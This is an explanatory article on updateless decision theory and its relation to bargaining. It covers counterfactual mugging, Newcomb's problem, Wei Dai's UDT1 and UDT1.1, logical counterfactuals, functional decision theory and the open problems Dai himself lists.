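# Updateless decision theory and bargaining

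## Choosing before and after an observation

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent acts on the plan that looked best before it made its observations, even if those observations now count against the plan. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed the theory in 2009, and other people developed it mostly in posts and comments on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and decision-making. UDT belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent with given beliefs and aims should choose. It is also relevant to game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. People act on what they expect of one another, especially in bargaining, and they expect different things from an agent that keeps to its plans than from one that reconsiders.

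### Counterfactual mugging

In most decisions, the plan that looked best beforehand still looks best when the time comes to carry it out. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes an exception. Omega, a being that predicts people's choices without error and never lies, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega is asking for the money. The agent hears of the game only now and will never meet Omega again.

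Before the toss, an agent that pays when asked could expect

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

while an agent that refuses could expect $0, since no money changes hands on either side of the coin. After the toss the sum is shorter. Paying costs $100 for certain, refusing costs nothing, and the $10,000 is out of reach whatever the agent does.

The halves in the first sum are the agent's *prior*, the probabilities it assigns before making the observation. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a reply from July 2009, traces them to the moment before Omega reports how the coin fell. The standard way to take in evidence, such as seeing tails, is *conditioning*, which sets the new probability of a claim to the old probability that the claim and the evidence are both true, divided by the old probability of the evidence. The probability of heads given tails is therefore 0 ÷ 0.5,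 or zero. A *policy* assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. "Pay if Omega asks" is part of a policy, and handing over five $20 notes is an action. *Expected utility* is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities (a dollar counts here as one unit of value). An *updateless* agent chooses by expected utility under the prior, while an *updateful* agent conditions first and uses the resulting probabilities.

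The stakes make little difference to the conflict. With these payoffs, the paying policy has the higher expected value whenever the probability of heads is above 100/10,100, just under one per cent, so the coin could be heavily biased towards tails. But conditioning on tails reduces the probability of heads to zero, so the prize then adds nothing to the expected value of paying, however large it is.

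The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports two results in favour of conditioning. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent who conditions and maximises expected utility will always accept free evidence that may bear on its decision. Brian Skyrms showed in 1993 that an agent who plans to learn in any other way will, in some specially built sequences of choices, pick a strategy that is sure to do worse than another it could have had. Both results concern settings in which the payoff on one branch does not depend on what the agent would have done on another. Omega breaks that condition, and seeing the coin, though free, harms an updateful agent. If the agent could make a binding promise before seeing the coin, it would promise to pay and would expect $4,950. Without such a promise, it refuses once it has seen tails, and because Omega can foresee this, it would have received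 nothing on heads either.

The conflict can also arise without a being like Omega. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) give a card game that they regard as equivalent. Alice draws a card that is High or Low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is High. Alice loses *p*² dollars, and Bob's own payoffs make it best for him to state his true belief. Bob cannot see Alice's face, but he reasons well about how she thinks. If Alice holds a Low card, showing it seems clearly right, because *p* is then zero and she loses nothing. But if she is someone who shows Low cards, Bob can infer from her silence on other occasions that the card is High, and she then loses a full dollar. That policy loses 50 cents on average. Never showing a card leaves Bob at one half and costs Alice 25 cents every time. She would therefore want to commit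 to silence before the deal, but would want to break that commitment once she held a Low card.

### Newcomb's problem

Counterfactual mugging is related to an older puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take a sealed box alone, or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the sealed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. *Evidential decision theory* evaluates an act by the probabilities of the outcomes conditional on the act. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, taking one box has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has an expected value of $11,000, so the theory recommends taking one. *Causal decision theory* counts only what the act brings about. It recommends taking both boxes,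 because the agent's choice can't change what is in the sealed box, and taking both yields $1,000 more whatever the probability that the million is there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes one-boxing as "auspicious" but not "efficacious", meaning that it indicates a good outcome but does not cause one.

People who take one box tend to leave richer, and critics of causal decision theory cite this as evidence against it. Its defenders answer that the predictor has set up a situation that rewards irrationality. They can even grant that a rational person who expected to face the boxes would do well to cultivate a disposition to take only one, while maintaining that the act of taking only one is a mistake. This position distinguishes the value of being a certain kind of agent from the value of that agent's acts, and the same distinction is central to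 counterfactual mugging.

Causal and evidential decision theory disagree about Newcomb's problem but agree about Omega's coin toss. In their usual forms, both condition on what the agent has seen. After tails, paying neither causes a $10,000 payment nor is evidence of one, so an agent following either theory keeps its $100. Before the toss, the same agent would have wanted a way to force itself to pay.

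### Plans that the agent will wish to drop

Decision theorists had terms for this predicament well before 2009, and their stock example is Ulysses. He wants to hear the sirens sing and then sail home, but he knows that once he hears them he will want to stay on their island for ever. A *naive* chooser assumes he can follow any plan and starts on the one he likes best. Naive Ulysses sails past unbound, intending to continue home, but stays on the island. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what he will want at each later point and picks the best plan that he will actually follow. Sophisticated Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast and reaches Ithaca, though being tied up is humiliating. A *resolute* chooser keeps to the plan he judged best at the start, so resolute Ulysses hears the sirens and sails home without being tied up.

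The philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle of 1983 is a better test of resoluteness than the story of Ulysses, because the sirens' song changes what Ulysses wants. In the puzzle, a billionaire will pay an agent a million dollars if, at midnight, the agent intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes one day of painful illness and no lasting harm. The money arrives in the morning, before the time for drinking, and the agent may not hire a hypnotist or arrange a penalty for backing out. A sophisticated agent foresees that by the afternoon it will have no reason to drink, so it cannot form the intention and does not get the money.

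Edward McClennen and David Gauthier, the philosophers most closely associated with resolute choice, hold that a rational agent would adopt the plan and drink. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), they argue that being rational means deliberating in the way that best serves one's concerns. Always choosing the act that best serves those concerns is a different way of deliberating, and it does worse in the toxin puzzle.

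Many people find drinking the toxin absurd. A more principled objection is that if an agent truly prefers, all things considered, not to drink, it is unclear what it would mean for the agent to drink by choice. An agent who cares about keeping its word has a reason to drink, but then that concern should be part of how the outcomes are described, so the agent is still following its preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that defenders of resolute choice may have a different problem in mind, in which the agent has no free choice at the later "choice points".

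If the agent had known about Omega's game a day early, these approaches would lead to different results. The naive agent resolves to pay but then keeps its $100, and it gains nothing from the resolution because Omega predicted that it would not pay. The sophisticated agent looks for a way to bind itself. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if it fails to pay Omega. Refusing then costs more than paying, so the agent pays. The resolute agent pays without a contract.

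In the game as Nesov states it, however, the agent had no warning and adopted no plan, so it has nothing to be resolute about. UDT goes further than McClennen and Gauthier here. In Demski and Garrabrant's informal summary, the agent does whatever its earlier self would have committed to do, even if that earlier self never considered the matter. Whether an agent ought to honour a commitment it never made is disputed.

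### Two games

Bargaining involves at least two parties with something at stake, while Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging involve only one. Two small games show most of what can go wrong between bargainers. In each table, the first number is the row player's payoff.

**Prisoner's Dilemma**

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

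**Chicken**

| | Swerve | Go straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Go straight** | 4, 1 | −10, −10 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* if no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium. It is also the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto-efficient, since both players would get 3 instead of 1 if they both cooperated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tried a game with this structure on two colleagues for a hundred rounds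 in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story about prisoners.

If the players are psychological twins who always choose alike, each faces a version of Newcomb's problem. An evidential reasoner compares 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates. A causal reasoner assigns a fixed probability *p* that the other cooperates, compares 3*p* for cooperating with 1 + 4*p* for defecting, and defects.

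Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other, has a different difficulty. Both swerving is efficient but is not an equilibrium, because a driver who expects the other to swerve gets 4 instead of 3 by going straight. The game has two equilibria without randomisation, and in each of them one driver goes straight while the other swerves. Both are efficient, but the drivers disagree about which is better. In a third equilibrium, each driver goes straight with probability 1/12. Each then gets about 2.83 on average, less than the 3 from both swerving, and they crash in one game out of 144 on average. A driver who could visibly lock his steering wheel before the other did would get 4, because the other would rather swerve and get 1 than crash and get −10, but if both lock their wheels, they crash.

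### Coherence and exploitability

Arguments for and against updateless choice often rely on two tests. The first is *coherence*, which has two requirements. The agent must be *dynamically consistent*, meaning that it later carries out the plan it adopted earlier, and its decision theory must be *self-endorsing*, meaning that the theory does not recommend switching to another. An updateful agent that learns of Omega's game a day ahead fails both requirements. It plans to pay but later does not, and beforehand it would give up any amount below $4,950 for a pill that turned it into an agent that pays.

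The other test is *exploitability*. An agent is exploitable if someone who knows how it decides can act in a way that leaves it worse off. Incoherence can make an agent exploitable. In the classic "money pump", Alex prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A, strongly enough to pay a dollar for each exchange. He starts with C and $100, trades for B, then A, then C again, and ends with C and $97.

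*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) presents subtler cases in which a blackmailer profits from knowing an agent's decision theory. In one, he plants a computer virus that will cost a causal agent at least $150 million unless it wires him $100 million. He plants the virus only if he is sure that the agent will pay. Once the virus is in place, paying costs less than refusing, so the causal agent pays. He therefore blackmails the causal agent but not an agent that would refuse.

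An evidential agent that cannot be frightened in this way can still be exploited by a different scheme. The agent believes there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether the scandal is real, writes to ask for $100 million, explaining that he sends the letter only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. Given the letter, paying is proof that there is no scandal, so the agent pays, even though its payment has no effect on the scandal. Its expected loss overall is about $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for an agent that throws such letters away.

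A more intelligent player can still end up with the smaller share. In the comments on *Another attempt to explain UDT*, cousin_it (2010) described a game in which two players each write down how much of $10 they demand. If the demands add up to more than $10, both players get nothing; otherwise each gets what they demanded. Two equally capable players might settle on $5 each. But a human who faces a far more intelligent opponent can write $9. The opponent predicts this demand and writes $1, the best reply.

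## What updateless decision theory says

Wei Dai wrote his theory for an agent that is a computer program, so he could say exactly what the agent is choosing. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), he asks the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S. It receives an input X, a string of bits that holds all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. It can't choose Y by running S, because the question is what S should be. According to *Timeline of decision theory*, the post appeared on 13 August 2009 and did not yet use the name "updateless decision theory". Its proposal is now known as UDT1.

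### UDT1

Dai first asks what follows if S, given X, returns Y instead of some other output Z. Any program that runs S on X as a subroutine then receives Y, and the rest of its run changes accordingly. Dai calls these changes the computational consequences of the choice. The choice also has logical consequences. If a program never runs S but contains a different subroutine that always gives the same output as S, that subroutine must return Y as well. Logical consequences cover the twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Omega, whose prediction depends on what S would do.

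Dai also represents the physical universe as a program. A *world-program* describes a possible world and runs S wherever the agent makes a decision in that world. Its *execution history* is the full record of what happens when it runs. Since the agent may not know which program describes its own world, Dai gives it a list of world-programs, P1, P2, P3 and so on, and a utility function over all their histories taken together. If the agent's preferences about one world do not depend on what happens in the others, this function separates into a utility for each history and a probability for each world-program, and these probabilities are the prior.

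Tyrrell McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, restates the proposal exactly. Let E be a sequence of execution histories, one for each world-program, and let U(E) be its utility. The agent also has a function M, which Dai calls its "mathematical intuition". M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the world-programs would have the histories in E if the algorithm returned Y on input X. For each pair of X and Y, these probabilities add up to one. When the algorithm receives X, it computes

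EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E), summed over every E,

for each possible output, and returns the output with the highest value.

The agent needs M because no realistic program can work out everything that follows from its own output. Dai does not explain how M gets its probabilities. He treats uncertainty about mathematics as an open problem, and calls using expected utility to handle it a "temporary placeholder". McAllister adds that M does not need full access to the world-programs' code, as long as it can supply the probabilities.

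Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging. The two worlds, heads and tails, each have a weight of one half, and the agent starts with $100 in both. (In Dai's version Omega asks for the money on heads; this report swaps the sides to match Nesov's version.) If S returns "pay" on the input "tails", the agent ends with $0 in the tails world and $10,100 in the heads world, an average of $5,050. If S returns "refuse", it ends with $100 in both. Paying is better by an average of $4,950, the same margin as in the calculation before the toss.

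Omega does not have to be perfect for this to work. Suppose it predicts payment with probability *q* if S pays and with probability *r* if S refuses. Paying then changes the agent's expected balance by

0.5 × $10,000 × (*q* − *r*) − 0.5 × $100 = $5,000 × (*q* − *r*) − $50.

This is positive whenever *q* is more than one percentage point above *r*, so a predictor only slightly better than chance is enough.

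When the agent sees tails, it finds out which input it has received, and therefore which output it is choosing, but it still gives the heads world a weight of one half. Dai's second example is meant to show that such an agent can learn from what it observes. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and it scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up. Every order of drawing has the same weight. If the first ball is red, the agent's next prediction doesn't affect its score in the orders that begin with white, because in those S never receives the input "red". Among the orders that begin with red, the second ball is red in 4/9 of cases, so predicting 4/9 gets the best average score. An agent that conditioned on the first ball would also predict 4/9.

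The same reasoning shows when updating and not updating come to the same thing. The prior expected utility of returning Y on input X is the sum of two parts:

EU(Y) = P(X) × (expected utility given X and Y) + (contribution of the worlds in which S never receives X).

If neither P(X) nor the second part depends on Y, both kinds of agent rank the outputs in the same order. This condition holds for the urn and for most everyday choices. In counterfactual mugging, the second part is $5,050 if the agent pays and $50 if it refuses, and an updateful agent leaves it out.

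Dai suggests a very long list of world-programs as the default. He borrows the physicist Max Tegmark's idea of a "Level IV" multiverse, in which every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically, and proposes that the agent have preferences over all of mathematics. The agent would then try to improve the parts that depend on its decisions and that it can reason about. Dai acknowledges that this requires fully general solutions to two unsolved problems, which are how to reason under mathematical uncertainty and how to translate vague human preferences into exact ones.

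### Two copies and four policies

In February 2010, Dai reported a flaw in UDT1, using a problem in which Omega copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same.

To choose between returning A and B on the input "1", copy 1 needs M to supply the other copy's output in each case. If M implies that the copies always match, both options are worth $0, and copy 1 has no reason to prefer either. If M implies that the copies always differ, both options are worth $10, and copy 1 may as well take A. But copy 2 runs the same code, finds the same tie, and also takes A, so they get nothing even though each expected $10.

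UDT1 can succeed here if M contains the right beliefs. If copy 1 expects copy 2 to choose B, and copy 2 expects copy 1 to choose A, each regardless of its own choice, then copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and both are paid. But if each expects the other to choose A, both choose B and get nothing. UDT1 doesn't favour the first set of beliefs over the second, so whoever builds the successful agent has already solved the problem and written the answer into M.

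Dai's repair, UDT1.1, has the agent choose a whole policy. In McAllister's notation, M(*f*, E) is the probability of the histories in E if the algorithm implemented the policy *f*. The agent finds the policy with the highest value of

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E),

and only then looks at its input and returns whatever that policy assigns to it. With two inputs and two outputs there are four policies.

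| Output on "1" | Output on "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two policies tie for first place, but the tie is now harmless because both copies run the same code on the same list and so choose the same policy. If the code breaks ties by taking the first policy listed, copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B. Copies that each tossed a coin would get $5 on average.

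Dai pointed out that the repair relies on the copies having the same code and the same preferences. Two programs that broke ties differently could pick different lines and end up with matching choices. Dai also concluded that if reasoning about the logical links between decisions does not always produce a good result for two copies with the same aim, it may well not produce a fair one for agents who want different things.

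UDT1.1 can also require a lot of computation. With two outputs and *n* inputs, there are 2ⁿ policies to compare, so twenty inputs give more than a million. However, the calculation does not depend on the input, so an agent that remembers the result never has to repeat it. LessWrong's *updateless decision theory* now defines the theory in its UDT1.1 form. A later version, UDT2, chooses among policies written as programs, which can spend time computing before they act.

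### What "if my program returned this" means

Both versions use M to work out what would happen if the algorithm returned a given output or implemented a given policy. But S is a deterministic program, so it implements only one policy, and whether it returns Y on X is a mathematical fact. To evaluate any other policy, the agent has to reason about something logically impossible, and neither version explains how to do that.

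There are two main proposals. One uses *logical conditional probabilities*, where the agent treats "S implements *f*" as a claim that might be true and conditions on it. The other uses *logical counterfactuals*, where the agent supposes that S implements *f*, changes whatever depends on it, and leaves everything else as it was. These proposals extend the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory from physical events to mathematical facts.

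SMK (2022), in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, writes out both variants of UDT1.1. If *o* stands for an outcome and □→ for "if this were so, then that would be so", the evidential variant maximises

Σ U(*o*) × P(*o* | S = *f*),

and the causal variant maximises

Σ U(*o*) × P(S = *f* □→ *o*).

The two, which SMK calls UEDT and UCDT, agree about a perfect twin but can disagree about an imperfect one. SMK considers two agents that both try to follow UDT but, because their computing power is limited, approximate it with different programs. In SMK's analysis, a causal agent therefore assumes that changing its own output would not change the other's, and defects. An evidential agent takes its own choice as evidence about the other's. If the two choices match with probability *m*, the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier give the evidential agent an expected payoff of 3*m*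 for cooperating and 5 − 4*m* for defecting, so it cooperates if *m* is above 5/7, about 71 per cent.

SMK takes this as a reason to prefer the evidential variant. Charlie Steiner replied that the argument treats the rules for drawing logical dependence too rigidly. He sees such models as practical tools, which different agents may draw differently to suit what they care about. People usually take another problem, Troll Bridge, to favour the causal variant, though SMK finds its lesson unclear.

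The five-and-ten problem shows that even a simple choice can be hard to get right. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and cares only about the money. If it knows its own code well enough to be certain that it will take the $10, it assigns probability zero to taking the $5. Conditioning on taking the $5 then means dividing zero by zero, so the agent has no expected value for the $5 to compare with that of the $10.

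An agent that works with proofs avoids the division but can take the wrong bill. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that receives whichever bill it takes. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Surprisingly, a proof that leads it to take the $5 can exist for this statement, P: "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0."

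Suppose P has a proof. If the agent searches long enough, it finds the proof and takes the $5. The first half of P is then true, because the agent does get $5. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the $10, and in ordinary logic an "if" statement with a false first part counts as true. So if P has a proof, P is true, and the agent can prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P. P therefore does have a proof, and the agent takes the $5. More thinking doesn't help, because the agent's choice makes P true.

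Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious counterfactual* and discuss several attempts to avoid it. The problem arises in the example partly because $10 is the default, while the agent needs a proof to choose $5. An agent that treats the two options equally could take whichever bill looks better in the first proof it finds. In the simple universe, it takes the $10. But if the universe is harder to predict and still behaves in the same way, a spurious proof can be shorter than a non-spurious one, and the agent finds it first.

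Another suggestion is that a real agent is never quite certain what it will do. This uncertainty makes the conditional probabilities defined, but not sensible. Suppose an agent almost always turns left, and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Conditional on turning right, it is broken, and many other bad things probably follow. An agent that always turns left for this reason has learned nothing about the road on the right. Soares and Fallenstein make the same objection to evidential reasoning in general, which can confuse an act's causes with its effects.

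The agent could also force itself to try each action now and then, at moments it cannot predict. It would then have real data about the $10 bill. Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* considers this remedy for agents that use logical inductors, algorithms that set probabilities for mathematical claims through a kind of betting market. Without forced trials, a trader in this market can bet that an action would turn out badly and lose nothing, because the agent then avoids the action and the bet is never tested. But forced trials give the wrong answer in other cases. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A single unpredictable theft might go unpunished because the interviewer could not have foreseen it, but the interviewer would reject an applicant with a settled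 policy of stealing. The agent needs to know the result of having that policy, and forced trials only give it data about stealing at random.

UDT does not rule out the mistake in the five-and-ten problem. McAllister's definition allows an M that gives probability one to receiving $5 if the agent takes the $5, and probability one to receiving $0 if it takes the $10. The agent would then correctly maximise expected utility by taking the $5. The right answer is obvious to people who look at the problem from outside, because they picture a universe with a gap where the agent goes and try different agents in the gap. Dai's world-programs are written from this outside point of view, with the places that run S already marked, but an agent inside the universe has to find those places itself.

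### Functional decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) later presented a closely related theory to academic philosophers under the name *functional decision theory* (FDT). Dai describes it as MIRI's variant of UDT. An FDT agent asks how it would like every instance of its decision function to behave, whether in its own head, in a twin or in a predictor's simulation. Wolfgang Schwarz explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* that Yudkowsky and Soares judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it turns out for the agent. Schwarz sides with causal decision theory and considers it rational to take both of Newcomb's boxes, even when both are transparent.

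*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates two ways in which FDT differs from causal decision theory. An ordinary causal graph has a point for each event and an arrow from each cause to its effect. A *mechanised* graph adds a point for the rule that governs each event. For the agent's decision D, this is the agent's decision rule, written D̃. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the agent's rule to the predictor's rule, because the predictor bases its forecast on what kind of agent it faces.

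With U for utility, *do*(…) for setting something from outside, and *obs* for what the agent has seen, the three theories maximise different quantities:

- evidential decision theory: E[U | D = *d*, *obs*]
- causal decision theory: E[U | *do*(D = *d*), *obs*]
- functional decision theory: E[U | *do*(D̃ = *d̃*)]

FDT is updateless because the last line leaves out *obs*. FDT also sets the rule instead of the act, and it uses a logical notion of causation, under which changing the agent's rule also changes the rule of anyone running the same code. Under a physical notion of causation, only the agent's own copy would change. An updateless theory could therefore use ordinary physical causation, and comparing FDT with such a theory shows which feature is responsible for which choice.

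| | Causal | Evidential | Updateless, physical causation | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Newcomb's problem** | two boxes | one box | one box | one box |
| **Newcomb's problem, both boxes transparent** | two boxes | two boxes | one box | one box |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin** | defect | cooperate | defect | cooperate |

In the transparent version, the predictor fills the second box if it expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. An evidential agent that sees the million already knows it is there, so its choice is no longer evidence about the box's contents, and it takes both boxes. The two updateless theories ignore the observation, so they still take into account the link between the agent's rule and the prediction, and they take only the second box. This result doesn't require logical causation, which matters in the last row, where neither twin physically influences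 the other.

Scott Garrabrant's classification of decision theories, which SMK reports, generalizes this separation. A theory can use conditional probabilities or counterfactuals, rely on the prior or on updated beliefs, and treat the agent as a physical object or as an algorithm. These three choices give eight theories. FDT combines counterfactuals, the prior and algorithms, so it needs an account of logical counterfactuals as much as UDT does.

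### UDT as a game for one player

AlephNeil's *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010) describes UDT more simply, without source code. It draws each problem as a game tree, which game theorists call the *extensive form*. Chance picks the branch at a Nature node, and the agent picks it at a Player node. Player nodes that look the same to the agent belong to one *information state*, and the agent must follow the same strategy at all of them. The tree can also contain Omega nodes, where the branch depends on the agent's strategy for some information state, even if the agent has not reached it yet. Once the strategy is fixed, each path through the tree has a definite probability. UDT's only instruction is to choose the strategy with the highest expected utility over the whole tree. An updateful agent first removes the branches that do not pass through its present information state.

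In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver who can predict people finds the agent stranded in the desert and will take it to town only if it is going to pay on arrival. AlephNeil assigns a utility of 0 to being left behind, 10 to reaching town without paying, and 9 to reaching town and paying. An agent that has reached town and considers only the branches still open compares 9 with 10 and keeps its money. Over the whole tree, however, a strategy of paying is worth 9 and not paying is worth 0. The agent's output here changes P(X) in the earlier formula, the probability that it receives the input.

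The tree also handles agents that forget. Suppose a driver's route has two exits that look identical, and at either one he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and passing both is worth 1. If he drives on with probability *p* at each exit, his expected utility is 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*², or 4*p* − 3*p*². This is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it is 4/3, compared with 1 if he always drives on and 0 if he always turns off.

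AlephNeil then argues that an Omega node is equivalent to a Player node in the same information state. This turns counterfactual mugging into a much less puzzling game, in which a coin lands and the player, who cannot see it, says yes or no. "Yes" costs $100 on tails and earns $10,000 on heads, so nobody would hesitate to say it. But the translation depends on views that AlephNeil lists, including that there is no difference in principle between a person and a machine that functions identically, and that every outcome of a random event really occurs. Someone who rejects these views can say that in Nesov's game the player does see the coin, and that seeing it matters.

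Drawing the tree can also hide the hardest question, which is what depends on the agent's output. In the Smoking Lesion problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself does no harm. The agent's choice is correlated with the lesion much as it is correlated with Newcomb's prediction, so the two trees look alike at first. AlephNeil's answer is that the lesion has, in effect, written part of the player's code in advance. UDT starts with a clean slate and ignores this, so the lesion belongs at a Nature node and the agent should smoke. One commenter who otherwise liked the post thought this seemed like cheating. Whoever draws the tree decides what depends on the agent's output by making each correlation a Nature node or an Omega node, so the model takes the answer to the question about logical counterfactuals as given.

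UDT also needs the entire tree at the outset. Demski and Garrabrant point out that it makes sense only if the agent's earlier self could foresee every possible situation, but a real agent sometimes thinks of possibilities it had never considered.

For bargaining, the most serious limit is that the tree has only one free player. AlephNeil says that UDT is little help in games with several players who each have their own aims. The agent has to treat the others as robots, work out from their code what they will do, and choose its best strategy in response. This method doesn't settle what to do when the others are reasoning about the agent in the same way.

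### Dai's seven open problems

By 2023, Dai had mostly stopped working on decision theory. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he listed the main problems that he had been trying to solve or had hoped others would:

1. *Indexical values.* People seem to care about themselves in particular, but UDT's utility function leaves no room for this.
2. *Commitment races.* The rush to commit first extends to the order in which agents work things out, and the obvious ways of being updateless about logic may not work.
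3. *Anthropic reasoning.* UDT turns disputes about what to infer from one's own existence into differences of preference, and it is unclear whether this is right or where the preferences would come from.
4. *Hidden defectors.* A few causal agents in a population of UDT agents can do better than the majority.
5. *Game theory.* Games between UDT agents are generally more confusing than games between causal agents.
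6. *Human beings.* UDT assumes an agent that can read its own source code, which people can't do.
7. *Logical conditionals and counterfactuals.* Nobody has settled how to define them, or whether the definitions would lead to reasonable decisions.

Dai wrote that he was "really not sure at this point whether UDT is even on the right track". He recalled that the theory had at first looked like a clear advance because it dealt with Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging, cooperation between twins and anthropic reasoning together. He had not expected the remaining problems to stay open for so long.

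Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, disagreed in the comments. She granted that the problems were open and did not defend any of the old formal versions of UDT, but she thought progress in her field supported the intuition behind the theory and many of its recommendations. Dai answered that her approach was still at an early stage, and that in his experience philosophical problems that look nearly solved tend to produce new ones. He still described most of the seven problems as "wide open".

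## Whether an updateless agent is coherent

An updateful agent that hears of Omega's game a day early would give up almost $4,950 for a way to make itself pay. Supporters of UDT take this as a sign that the agent reasons badly. Their argument has three premises:

1. A rational agent whose aims stay the same never needs to bind its later self.
2. An updateful agent that expected counterfactual mugging would pay for a way to bind itself.
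3. It would need to do so only because it updates on how the coin landed.

If all of these premises are true, choosing by updated beliefs is sometimes irrational. UDT avoids the conflict by keeping the same prior throughout, but critics can challenge each premise.

### Why an agent would bind itself

Ulysses needed a rope because the sirens would change his aims, not because his reasoning was faulty. That explanation doesn't apply to Omega's game, which leaves the agent's aims unchanged. Binding can also be expensive. Suppose the agent pays $1,000 before the toss for a contract that will force it to hand over the $100. It ends up $9,000 ahead on heads and $1,100 behind on tails. An agent that would have paid without a contract ends up $10,000 ahead or $100 behind, so it does $1,000 better however the coin lands.

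Causal decision theorists can't easily dismiss a loss like this. They defend taking both of Newcomb's boxes by arguing that nobody should choose an act they know to be worse than some identifiable alternative. As Schwarz reports in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Arif Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports a version of it for sequences of choices. The agent knows that buying the contract and then paying Omega is $1,000 worse than paying without a contract. A causal theorist can answer that the cheaper sequence was never available, because the agent knew that it would refuse to pay without a contract.

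Another answer is that the agent before the toss and the agent after it are in effect two choosers. Pettigrew (2023) notes in *On choosing how to choose* that some philosophers treat each decision as the work of a different self, or "timeslice". A series of selves can be certain to lose money even if none of them is irrational. On this view, the earlier self wants to bind the later one for the same reason that one person sometimes wants to bind another, and wanting this is not evidence that either self reasons badly.

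It is hard to deny that an updateful agent would pay for binding in the game as described, but it would not want to adopt UDT in full. Suppose a causal agent can rewrite itself on Monday. It would want its later self to keep giving equal weight to both sides of a coin that lands on Tuesday. It has no reason to want the same for a coin it saw land tails on Sunday, because it already gives heads a probability of zero. It would therefore become updateless about what it learns after Monday but keep relying on everything it had learned before. UDT treats both coins the same way.

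Whether a causal agent wants to bind itself also depends on when the prediction is made. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) mention a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor relies on the agent's DNA at birth. At any point after birth, a causal agent sees no way to influence the prediction, so it would not want to bind itself to take one box. A causal agent also would not want to become updateless if it could hide among UDT agents and profit from their cooperation, as in one of Dai's open problems. Updateful agents often want to bind themselves, but not in every case where UDT's advice differs from that of their own theory.

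### Sophisticated choice

Dynamic consistency alone can't show that a rational agent pays Omega. A sophisticated chooser that can't bind itself plans from the start to refuse and then refuses, so its choices are consistent with its plan.

Dai replied to this objection with the stricter test of self-endorsement. A sophisticated agent that could rewrite its decision theory before the toss would become one that pays. Without that ability, it stays consistent by giving up a plan worth $4,950, which it would have kept if it could have trusted itself to carry it out.

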